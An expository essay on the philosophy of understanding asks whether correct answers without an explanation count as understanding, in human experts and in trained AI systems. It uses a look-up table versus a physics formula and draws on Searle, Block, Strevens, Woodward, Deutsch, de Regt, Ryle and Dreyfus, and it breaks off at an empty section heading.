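# Solving problems without an explanation: does it count as understanding, in people and in machines?

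## What the question asks

Understanding, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, means grasping how the parts of something fit together, rather than just knowing separate facts about it. A pupil who knows that most coasts have two high tides a day has begun to understand the tides once she can work out what would happen if the Moon were farther away. The ability to give right answers and the ability to say why they are right usually grow together. But people with long practice at a task often answer correctly without being able to say why, and computer systems trained on examples now do the same on a very wide range of problems, including proofs that mathematicians struggle to explain. The question is whether such a solver understands what it solves, or whether understanding also requires an account of why the answers are right that determines the answers in new cases too.

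*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed falls. EQUATION calculates the distance with the Newtonian formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s² at the Earth's surface. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of inputs correctly and EQUATION 76%. LOOK-UP can be more accurate for times in its table because the observed falls include the effect of air friction, which the formula ignores.

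Chen and colleagues describe two scientists who agree on all the facts just given but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because he or she holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode holds that the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data.

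Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds and the input is 2.5. EQUATION squares 2.5 to get 6.25, multiplies by 9.8 and halves the result, which gives 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 and returns nothing. An engineer might patch the table with a rule for averaging neighbouring entries. Leaving air friction aside, the entries would be 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three, so the patched table would return 31.9, a little over a metre too far. The patch is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right or nearly right answers over a limited range of cases. Doubling the gap between entries quadruples the error halfway between them, and the rule can't be used past the last entry because there is no later entry to average with.

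EQUATION also works when the conditions change. Replace 9.8 with 1.6, roughly the value on the Moon, and the formula gives 5 metres for the same 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP would need a new table, measured on the Moon. The philosopher James Woodward thinks that "grasping" or "seeing" amounts to being able to answer questions of this sort ("what if things had been different?"). Dr Benchmark can still reply that the test was too narrow, and that a better one, with unlisted times and other planets, would have put EQUATION first. Performance would then still decide the matter, but on a broader test.

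### Three distinctions

The two systems differ in three ways that people often treat as one. The first is whether the solver can state the basis of its answers. The second is whether that basis is a structure from which many answers follow or a list with an entry for each answer. The third is whether the basis explains why the answers are right or only produces them.

A solver can state the basis of its answers without having structure, or have structure without being able to state that basis. A student who has memorized LOOK-UP's table can recite the basis of every answer she gives, but the table is still a list. EQUATION has structure, but it only prints distances and cannot report the formula that produced them. Philosophers say a solver has a tacit theory when it cannot state its principles but its structure mirrors the causes of its answers. The standard human example of success without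 explanation is the chicken-sexer, who correctly sorts chicks into male and female but cannot give any grounds for the sorting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), people will readily say that the chicken-sexer knows the sex of the chick, but find it much less plausible that someone could understand the American Civil War and be unable to explain anything about it. The example doesn't settle whether the chicken-sexer relies on a large store of remembered chicks or a compact rule about their anatomy, since either could produce the same sorting.

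Someone can also state the right cause without having an explanation. Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher of knowledge, imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravitational pull causes the tides. She can name the cause but doesn't grasp how it produces the effect, such as why there are two high tides a day instead of one, and Pritchard expects her to keep asking. A car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen before, and predict how a change in one part will affect the others, seems to have this explanatory grasp, whether or not she can put it into words well.

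Structure without explanation is harder to illustrate, because people disagree about what explains what, but Kepler's laws of planetary motion are a usable example. They describe the orbits as ellipses and relate the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit. They are compact and also hold for planets unknown to Kepler. Newton's laws entail them and explain why they hold. Chen and colleagues use the pair to illustrate a view, rooted in Philip Kitcher's work, that one model is deeper than another if it includes more basic principles. By that standard EQUATION is not very deep either. Its formula follows from assuming constant acceleration, but it doesn't include a reason why the acceleration should be constant, or why a heavy body should fall no faster than a light one. Whether EQUATION explains falling or only summarises it depends on how much of the rest of Newton's mechanics supports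 it.

Intuition here means a learned ability to reach answers without stating or consulting reasons. This makes it unstated by definition, but doesn't imply that it is a list of answers or that it has no explanatory content.

### What understanding is, and what is only evidence of it

Dr Decode stands for model-based accounts, on which understanding consists in something inside the system, such as a representation or an algorithm. Dr Benchmark stands for ability-based accounts, on which it consists in what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems or answer questions about changed conditions. A score on a good test can be a sample of understanding if understanding is an ability, but it is only a symptom if understanding is an internal model, in which case only examining the system's internals comes close to observing understanding itself. Chen and colleagues think that many disputes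 about machines are unproductive because the parties never say which kind of understanding they mean.

Both families of accounts have problems. Someone who regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation does not seem to understand it, even if neuroscientists were to find information in his brain that corresponds to the law. This suggests that an internal model must contribute to performance to count as understanding. There is also no agreement on which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting them can be unreliable. Ability-based accounts have to infer an ability from limited observations of performance. EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, but that does not settle whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. One way to decide is to look at how it works, which uses internal structure at least as evidence. Some accounts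 require both internal structure and ability. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles that connect the model to its target, and reliable prediction as a result.

Some philosophers hold that understanding also depends on a system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and that conversations with a different but similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the AI understands only the Alex it has dealt with must appeal to its history, since its internal state and abilities fit both patients equally well. Other philosophers require experience, and hold that nobody understands grief without knowing what it is like. This requirement is more plausible for grief than for falling bodies. The feeling of having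 understood something is a poor guide to whether one has. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

### Two arguments that right answers are not enough

The best-known argument against treating performance as proof of understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. The main reply is that the man is only part of a system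 that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer is less conclusive than Searle thinks, because whatever carries out a process may be a bad judge of what the process produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Cole's example in which each of his neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, and they would find it implausible that their joint activity produced such an understanding, but they would be wrong. Even if the Chinese Room argument succeeds, it doesn't distinguish a solver with a theory from a solver with a list. The argument covers every program, however the program works,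 because Searle insists that no purely formal principles could be sufficient for understanding. A person could follow them without understanding anything, and he applies this reasoning to EQUATION as much as to LOOK-UP.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that a machine could respond sensibly to any series of remarks without being intelligent. He writes about intelligence, not understanding. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a very large team wrote down all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and a machine stored the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks one that begins with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence. It could converse for an hour as well as a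 person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block discusses an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred. The table then needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and that a logically possible counterexample refutes a definition whether or not anybody could build it. That seems right, but the table's size still matters as evidence. If no feasible table could sustain such broad conversation, then a real machine that does so is not a table, and its performance is a good reason to expect some more economical organisation inside. The reason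 is not decisive, because Block also suggests that a smaller vocabulary and a bag of conversational tricks might make a passable imitation feasible. It also doesn't show what the organisation is. Block says only that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, and wishes he could say more.

### Where neural networks come in

Engineers do not write a table or a formula into a neural network. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights start out random. To train a network on falling bodies, an engineer feeds in a time, compares the output with the measured distance and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a small change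 in each weight, and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L is the loss and η (eta) sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the outputs lie close to the measurements. The weights might then be a store of examples, a patchwork of heuristics, or something that works like the formula. A low loss on the training cases is compatible with all three.

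A language model is a neural network that processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that might come next in a sequence. Training on a large body of writing raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. People often use the model with search engines and other tools, and Chen and colleagues warn that claims about understanding need to specify which system they are about. If a person prompts the model at every step, the solution is evidence about the person and the model together.

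Researchers who examine the inside of a network look for circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out one procedure. In the network for falling bodies, a circuit might be a group of units that squares the time and passes the result on. An experimenter can test this with an intervention, leaving the input at two seconds but setting those units to the state they take for three seconds. If the units do square the time, the network's answer should change from 19.6 metres to 44.1.

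The alternative to looking inside the network is to change the task. New cases from the same source as the training cases test whether the network can handle similar cases. Out-of-distribution cases differ from the training cases in range, combination or rule. A difference in range is the easiest to work through. Suppose that training covered falls of up to five seconds, and that the network uses a common kind of unit, which outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of the network's output is then a line made of straight pieces. With enough short pieces, the line follows the curve very closely up to five seconds, but after its last bend it continues straight. If it leaves the five-second mark (122.5 metres) at the curve's slope there, it reaches 367.5 metres at ten seconds, where the formula gives 490.

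A feather on the Moon would be a new combination for a network whose training covered steel balls on the Earth and the Moon but feathers only on the Earth. The rule itself changes if the body sinks through thick oil, where it soon stops accelerating. EQUATION would fail there too, so not every failure out of distribution shows that a theory is absent.

It is often hard to tell which cases differ from those a language model was trained on, because the training text is enormous and developers tend to keep it private. This makes human exams awkward to use as tests for these models. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Such a score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because in people it tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had no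 legal experience, and that its score might not reflect the same ability to generalise as a person's would.

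## The view that understanding requires an explanation

The idea that someone can get good results without understanding them goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Metaphysics*, he compares two people who treat the sick. The first has seen a remedy help Callias, Socrates and many others who had a certain disease. Aristotle calls this experience. The second can judge that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease, such as bilious people with a burning fever, and also knows why it helps. Aristotle calls this art, by which he means something closer to expertise backed by a theory.

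Aristotle says that experienced people succeed more often than people who have only the theory, because a doctor has to cure Callias and not mankind in general, and someone who knows only the general rule may not see how it applies to the patient. He still thinks that understanding belongs to art, since people with only experience know that a thing is so but not why. He adds that a practical sign of the difference is that only those who know the cause can teach. A brilliant practitioner who can't explain anything is therefore not a counterexample to his view.

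His contrast combines knowing a general rule with knowing why it holds. A doctor could know that the remedy works for all bilious patients with fevers without knowing why, much as Kepler had laws that covered every planet without Newton's reason for them. Modern defenders of the view emphasize knowing why.

### Grasping a correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) holds that someone understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument from laws of nature or a description of a causal process. To grasp an explanation, a person has to see that its propositions are true and how they lead to the phenomenon.

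Grasping takes more than knowing. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws, and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's, but does not see how. For a circular orbit the entailment takes only a few steps. The Sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force of GMm/r², where r is the radius of the orbit and G is a constant. A body moving in a circle at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in one year, T, so v is 2πr/T. Setting the two forces equal and rearranging gives

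T² = 4π²r³ / GM

which is Kepler's law relating the length of the year to the size of the orbit. Anyone who has followed the steps can see that m cancels, so a heavier planet in the same orbit would have the same year. Someone who only knows that a derivation exists cannot see this. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, later proposed that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. This makes part of grasping something that other people can test.

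The explanation must also be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Strevens says they don't understand how the canyon formed, even if their story is consistent and they grasp every part of it. He accepts that "understand" has a narrower sense, which requires only an explanation that would be correct if its premises were true, but he thinks people almost never use the word that way. Understanding a theory doesn't require the theory to be correct. People who believed the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, did not understand combustion. But a historian of chemistry can understand the theory, because she can use it to explain what they explained with it.

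On this view, a person can understand something without being able to put the explanation into words. Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to tell anyone why without showing them the orrery. Peter Lipton offered this as a case of understanding without explanation. Strevens replies that the person grasps an explanation and just can't articulate it. A machine that doesn't state its reasons could therefore also understand, if it grasped them. But in 2013 Strevens did not try to say what grasping is, calling the question perhaps the deepest in philosophy. Without an answer, it is hard to say what would count as grasping in a network of weights.

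Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), thinks that understanding why something happens is knowing a correct explanation of it, and that grasping needs no special mental act. The standard for good understanding is the kind of knowledge that scientists get by using evidence to compare plausible rival explanations and believing whatever the comparison supports. Aristotle's doctor might suppose that the remedy cures the fever, but the fever might also have passed by itself. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones would help to decide. On Khalifa's account, people understand better if they know more of the correct explanations and how these connect, or if their beliefs come closer to what such testing would support. Someone who merely believes a roughly correct explanation has a minimal understanding. Khalifa judges Lipton's cases by the same standard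 and counts them as at best approximations to knowing an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Bradford Skow that is a problem for such a simple account. A person may know that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, but not know how acid turns it red. Skow says this person knows why it turned red without understanding why. Stephen Grimm objects that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, even if they know nothing about the chemistry. Others allow a little understanding in these cases. That seems the best answer, and it suits Khalifa, whose account has room for degrees. But it makes the lowest degree very easy to reach, since a pupil who has picked up one true sentence about acid and believes it would already have some understanding.

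### What someone who understands can do

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so takes more than having the correct explanation. It also requires "cognitive control" over the relation between the fact and the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her example of someone who believes, on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. He has the right reason but only a dim sense of how it supports the conclusion, so he can do very little with it.

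Hills lists six abilities that come with cognitive control. The seasons are a convenient example to run them on. The Earth's axis leans about 23.4° from upright and points the same way all year, so the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December and January. In the half that leans away, the Sun stays lower in the sky and the days are shorter. Someone who understands why London is colder in January than in July can do the following:

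1. Follow the explanation when another person gives it, perhaps with a lamp and a globe.
2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. Told that London leans away from the Sun in January, she infers that it is cold there.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. Told that Sydney leans towards the Sun in January, she infers that it is warm there.
5. Supply the reason when given the fact.
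6. Supply a similar reason when given a similar fact. Asked why the Sun doesn't set in the far north of Norway in June, she answers that the region leans so far towards the Sun that it stays in the light while the Earth turns.

A pupil who has memorised a paragraph about London can recite the reason on request, and perhaps draw the conclusion from it, but she can't do the same for summer in Sydney or the midnight sun in Norway. So it is mainly the fourth and sixth abilities that distinguish her from someone who understands, and only if nobody has taught her those answers as well. A language model's training text probably contains many explanations of the Australian summer and the midnight sun. Hills asks for cases that are similar but not identical to the original, but doesn't say how different they must be.

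In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that an explanation shows how the thing explained would have differed if its causes had been different. To apply this test to the seasons, we vary the Earth's tilt. In London, at latitude 51.5°, the noon Sun stands at 38.5° (90° minus the latitude) plus the tilt at midsummer, and 38.5° minus the tilt at midwinter. With the actual tilt of about 23.4°, the two angles are about 62° and 15°. The sunlight falling on flat ground is proportional to the sine of the angle, so, ignoring the atmosphere, London gets about 3.4 times as much at noon in midsummer as in midwinter. If the tilt were 10°, the angles would be 48.5° and 28.5°, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. With no tilt, the noon Sun would stand at 38.5° every day.

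A list of London's temperatures for every day of the last hundred years would predict next January's temperatures rather well. But it would be of little use for predicting them if the Earth's axis had a different tilt, just as LOOK-UP was of little use for the Moon, and another hundred years of entries wouldn't help.

A list of what has happened can also mislead about cases that look familiar. Swallows leave Britain in autumn and return in spring, so a record of sightings is a fair guide to warm weather. But if somebody keeps swallows in an aviary over the winter, anyone relying on that record will predict a warm January. Woodward's questions are about interventions, in which someone changes one thing and sees what else changes as a result. Nobody can answer them from the list alone, because it records only that swallows and warmth go together. Someone who knows that the Earth's tilt causes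 the seasons can tell that keeping swallows won't make January warmer.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* roughly measures a person's understanding by the range of changed circumstances they can anticipate and the precision of their predictions. For science, it also requires the ability to explain, because people can often predict how a thing will behave without being able to make that knowledge explicit. Woodward's test doesn't require an explanation, and EQUATION passes it for changes in time and gravity without being able to explain anything. The test is also harder to apply in mathematics, where it is unclear what it would mean for seven not to have been prime. But mathematicians also distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it.

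### Prediction without explanation

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch accepts that bad explanations can make correct predictions, but argues that they are bad because they are easy to vary. A good explanation, in his view, is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for.

Deutsch uses the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, gets her back by agreeing that she will return to Hades for part of every year. While Persephone is away, Demeter's grief makes the world cold and barren. The myth correctly predicts a winter every year, but nothing about winter requires these gods or this agreement. Deutsch makes up another version that fits the seasons equally well. In it, Persephone escapes, then returns to the underworld each spring and takes revenge on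 Hades by cooling it, which drives its heat up to the surface.

The myth is also testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. A Greek who learned that Australia has summer during Greece's winter could have repaired the myth by saying that Demeter drives the warmth away from wherever she is, into the other half of the world. The repaired myth would agree with the observations, but the Greek would be no closer to understanding the seasons. By contrast, no small adjustment would save the tilt theory if summer came to both hemispheres in the same month, because the two hemispheres cannot both tilt towards the Sun at once.

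A look-up table does badly by Deutsch's criterion, even though an observation fixes each entry, because anyone can invent an entry for an unlisted case without changing the rest. By contrast, changing the Earth's tilt changes the expected sunlight in every city on almost every day. But the criterion is hard to turn into a measurement, because how easily people can vary an explanation depends on what else they believe. A Greek with firm views about Demeter's character might have found the myth less flexible than Deutsch does.

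Deutsch concludes that prediction is not the purpose of science, and that an excellent predictor could leave us without the understanding we want. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines that an alien visitor gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but never explains it. If we gave the oracle the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode at take-off, but not explain why or what to change. We would have to think of a better design ourselves, and for that we would need explanations. He adds that, in a sense, we already have such an oracle, because the physical world gives us the result of any experiment we perform.

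Limited oracles of this kind now exist. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that deep neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred. His main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and has a public database covering more than 200 million proteins. King notes that people generally choose the problem, the data and the measure of success for such a system, and that it does not necessarily form explanatory hypotheses or design decisive experiments. This fits Deutsch's picture, but an oracle that can answer many questions quickly can do more than he suggests. An engineer could have a computer generate a million random spaceship designs, ask the oracle about each and build the best. This works only if some of the designs are good, and the engineer may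 not know why the finished ship flies. Deutsch could take that as support for his view, but his practical argument is weaker if trial and error on a large enough scale can replace some of the explanations he thought a designer would need.

### A theory its user can work with

Henk de Regt agrees that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) he argues that the explanation must be consistent, fit the observations, and draw on a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it. A theory is intelligible to them if its qualities suit their skills, so that they can use it. One sign of this is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the theory that a gas consists of molecules flying about and hitting the walls of their container can work out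 what happens when someone heats a sealed bottle of gas without using an equation. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises.

For De Regt, understanding requires a skill, and other people can check whether a physicist has it. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic in the philosophy of science, distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy people as much as a good one. De Regt also distrusts the feeling of having understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding.

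Strevens thinks that requiring this kind of skill is too strict. Many people who understand the tides could never have put together the explanation from gravitational physics. He says that being able to construct such an explanation is strong evidence of understanding but not necessary for it. He grants that understanding a theory, as opposed to a phenomenon, may well consist in being able to explain things with it.

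Physicists can use quantum mechanics skilfully and still say they don't understand it. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), quotes the remark that "nobody understands quantum mechanics" from Richard Feynman, one of the most skilful users the theory has had. By de Regt's criterion, the theory was intelligible to Feynman if he could see roughly what it would imply before he did the calculations. Strevens says that physicists understand general relativity in that they can explain other things with it, but if the theory is fundamental, nobody understands why it is true, and the same distinction applies to quantum mechanics.

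EQUATION only calculates, and has no way of predicting roughly what will happen without a calculation. Oddly, this means that by de Regt's test the theory is intelligible to the physicist who wrote the program but not to the program.

### Understanding from false theories

If understanding requires a correct explanation, much of science seems not to provide understanding. The ideal gas model, which physicists use to explain why halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure (Boyle's law), falsely assumes that the molecules exert no forces on one another at a distance. Some models in evolutionary biology assume infinite populations, and many in economics assume perfectly rational people. Yet scientists seem to learn a good deal from these models.

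Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that understanding does not have to be true to the facts in the way that knowledge does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elgin compares an idealised model to a paint sample in a hardware shop. A sample of jonquil yellow may differ slightly from the real shade but still show a customer what the shade is like. Potochnik argues that the world contains too many tangled causes for anyone to follow, so scientists pick out the patterns that interest them and may get those right, but only by misrepresenting the rest.

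Strevens replies that the apparently false assumptions in such models should be read as claims about what makes no difference to the thing being explained. When a physicist sets the long-range forces to zero, the claim is that these forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law approximately holds, which is true. The usual account of the seasons can be read the same way. Textbooks often draw the Earth's orbit as a circle, but it is slightly oval. The Earth is about 3% closer to the Sun in early January than in early July, so the whole planet gets about 7% more sunlight in early January. London still has its winter then, so the circle can stand for the true claim that the shape of the orbit doesn't determine which half of London's year is colder. By the same reasoning, an economic model that assumes perfect rationality is correct only if people's irrationality makes no difference to what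 the model explains. Strevens says this is often far from obvious.

The reply is good when someone can put the missing factor back and see whether the result changes. It also suggests that the dispute is smaller than it seemed. Potochnik wants to explain how a particular gas in a particular container actually behaves, and the forces do make some difference to that. Strevens wants to explain something more abstract, such as the fact that the gas expanded, which doesn't depend on the details of how it expanded. They might agree on much of the rest if they agreed on what they were explaining.

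Theories that are fundamentally false are harder for Strevens. Newton treated gravity as a force, and general relativity does not, but it would be strange to say Newton understood nothing about the tides. De Regt avoids the problem because he requires only that a theory fit the observations and be consistent and usable. This weakens his objection to the creationists, because he can fault their explanation for not fitting the evidence but not simply for being false. Strevens could answer that the differences between Newton's gravity and Einstein's make almost no difference to the tides. He would then have to explain why no similar reading rescues phlogiston.

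The same standard applies to EQUATION, which ignores air friction. The formula explains why a steel ball dropped from a rooftop falls about four times as far in two seconds as in one, because friction has very little effect on that ratio. It explains almost nothing about the fall of a feather, which friction largely determines.

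## The view that skilled intuition can be understanding

Strevens allows that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words. Some philosophers go further and hold that a skill can amount to understanding even with no explanation behind it. The best-known argument on their side, from Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), is about intelligence in general. Ryle attacked what he called intellectualism, the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person considers a rule or principle and then applies it.

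### Ryle's regress

According to the intellectualist, a carpenter can drive in a screw intelligently only if she first thinks about an instruction for doing so. But she can also do well or badly at choosing an instruction that suits the screw and seeing how it applies to this piece of wood. To do that intelligently, she would first have to think about a further instruction, for choosing and applying instructions. She would need another instruction to apply that one, and so on, and would never get to the screw. Ryle compares this to borrowing money, which nobody could do if nobody had any to begin with.

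Hertzberg's *Acting Automatically* (2023) presents the regress with a similar example and concludes that people must be able to use at least some skills without guidance from instructions. Ryle draws the stronger conclusion that people normally act intelligently without considering a rule. The regress alone doesn't prove Ryle's conclusion, but it removes the main reason for denying it.

Reasoning raises the same difficulty. Ryle borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Suppose the premises are that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale. The teacher adds the premise that if both are true, then Moby Dick is a mammal. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The pupil lacks the ability to infer some facts from others, and adding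 more premises can't supply it.

Ryle's view is awkward for anyone who identifies understanding with knowing an explanation, if an explanation is a set of propositions. Strevens requires a person to see how the propositions lead to the phenomenon, and if Ryle is right, seeing this is a skill. Understanding then involves skill even on accounts that require an explanation, though it doesn't follow that skill alone is enough for understanding.

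Ryle thinks that even knowing a plain fact takes skill. Suppose someone has memorised that Henley is 23 miles from Oxford, and then learns that Nettlebed is on the same road, 5 miles short of Henley. If he can't work out that Nettlebed is 18 miles from Oxford, then he doesn't effectively know how far away Henley is, although he can recite the figure. Like LOOK-UP with its stored distances, he has what Ryle calls "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

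An intellectualist might answer that a good chess player knows the maxims of chess implicitly, even if she has never put them into words. Ryle dismisses this as a shuffle, because she could teach a weak opponent every maxim she can think of, and he might recite them all and still play badly. If knowing the maxims explicitly doesn't make him a good player, it is hard to see how knowing them implicitly could explain why she is one. This objection works well against the idea that tacit knowledge is a hidden store of sentences, but less well against an account such as Martin Davies's, on which tacit knowledge lies in the causes of a person's answers.

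### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. They reply that Ryle's regress argument depends on the false assumption that using one's knowledge of a fact always takes a separate act of thinking about it. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but she rarely thinks about it. This reply may miss Ryle's point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, "knowing that" in this argument means considering instructions in order to guide one's actions, so the regress was not aimed at knowledge that people use without thinking about it.

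*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* sets out Stanley and Williamson's analysis of knowing how. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some method w, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this under a "practical mode of presentation". Without the second condition, someone who had only watched cyclists might count as knowing how to ride because she knew that w was a way for her to do it, even though she would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson explain modes of presentation with the example of a man who sees someone with burning trousers in a mirror and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He thinks of the fact as "his trousers are on fire", not as "my trousers are on fire", which would make him reach for water.

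Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives a football example of the problem, in which a player knows that he should kick the ball in a certain way but still doesn't know how to score. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes of presentation can't solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sees no reason to take the proposal seriously. The worry is that knowing a fact in the "practical" way may just mean having the skill. If the only way to tell whether Hannah knows the fact in the practical way is to see whether she can ride, the analysis hasn't explained her ability.

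This dispute has limited bearing on understanding. Whether Hannah's know-how is a skill or knowledge of a fact, she may know that steering into a fall keeps her upright and have no idea why. Neither side has shown that knowing how to do something is enough for understanding why it works.

### Polanyi and Dreyfus

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million, for example, but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi claimed that such knowledge cannot be put into words, which *Inferring and Explaining* treats as a deliberate exaggeration. People can describe most skills, but their descriptions are usually vague and sometimes misleading.

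Polanyi also offered an explanation of why this happens. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) illustrates it with a large portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells composed of many small photographs. Viewers who examine the photographs one at a time lose sight of Wells. To see her, they have to rely on the photographs without attending to them. Similarly, people rely on many clues to recognise a face, and if they attend to the clues, they no longer use them in the same way, so what they report is incomplete. This is a good reason to distrust experts' descriptions of their own skills, but someone studying the skills from outside might still be able to describe them. Ryle says that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

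Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, thought that experts no longer follow rules at all. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. With experience, she also starts to respond to things nobody has defined for her, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and attends only to what is relevant to it. After more practice, she sees at once what matters in a situation but still has to work out what to do. As an expert, she also sees what to do at once, and changes gear without thinking about it. The Dreyfus brothers thought she responds to the similarity between this situation and many others she has met, and denied that she is applying the novice's rules quickly or unconsciously.

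Dreyfus also claimed, as Lowney reports, that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Self-driving cars now drive in traffic, so he was wrong. He was also sceptical about chess programs, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue did follow explicit instructions, but it made up for its lack of a grandmaster's intuition by examining up to about 200 million positions a second. Self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks that learn from examples, so their makers didn't have to write down everything a driver knows. Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody could write it all down, but he was wrong to infer that no computer could acquire the skill.

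These failures don't refute his claim about people, since a machine can succeed without working as an expert does. Experiments on experts are a better test of whether they consult rules. But even if Dreyfus is right that they don't, his experts may not have much understanding. Someone who responds to a situation because it resembles remembered ones seems more like LOOK-UP, with a very good method for finding similar entries, than like EQUATION.

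The sociologist Harry Collins also said that computers would never drive in traffic, arguing that driving takes social knowledge. But he thinks bodily skills can be explained in principle, because if a machine can ride a bicycle, people can analyse it and say how its parts keep it upright. Lowney replies that this doesn't hold for neural networks, because programmers cannot directly tell what the units between the input and the output are doing. Anyone with access to a network can read its weights, but a list of millions of numbers does little to explain its skill, just as a list of the connections between a cyclist's nerves would do little to explain hers.

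### Lipton's cases

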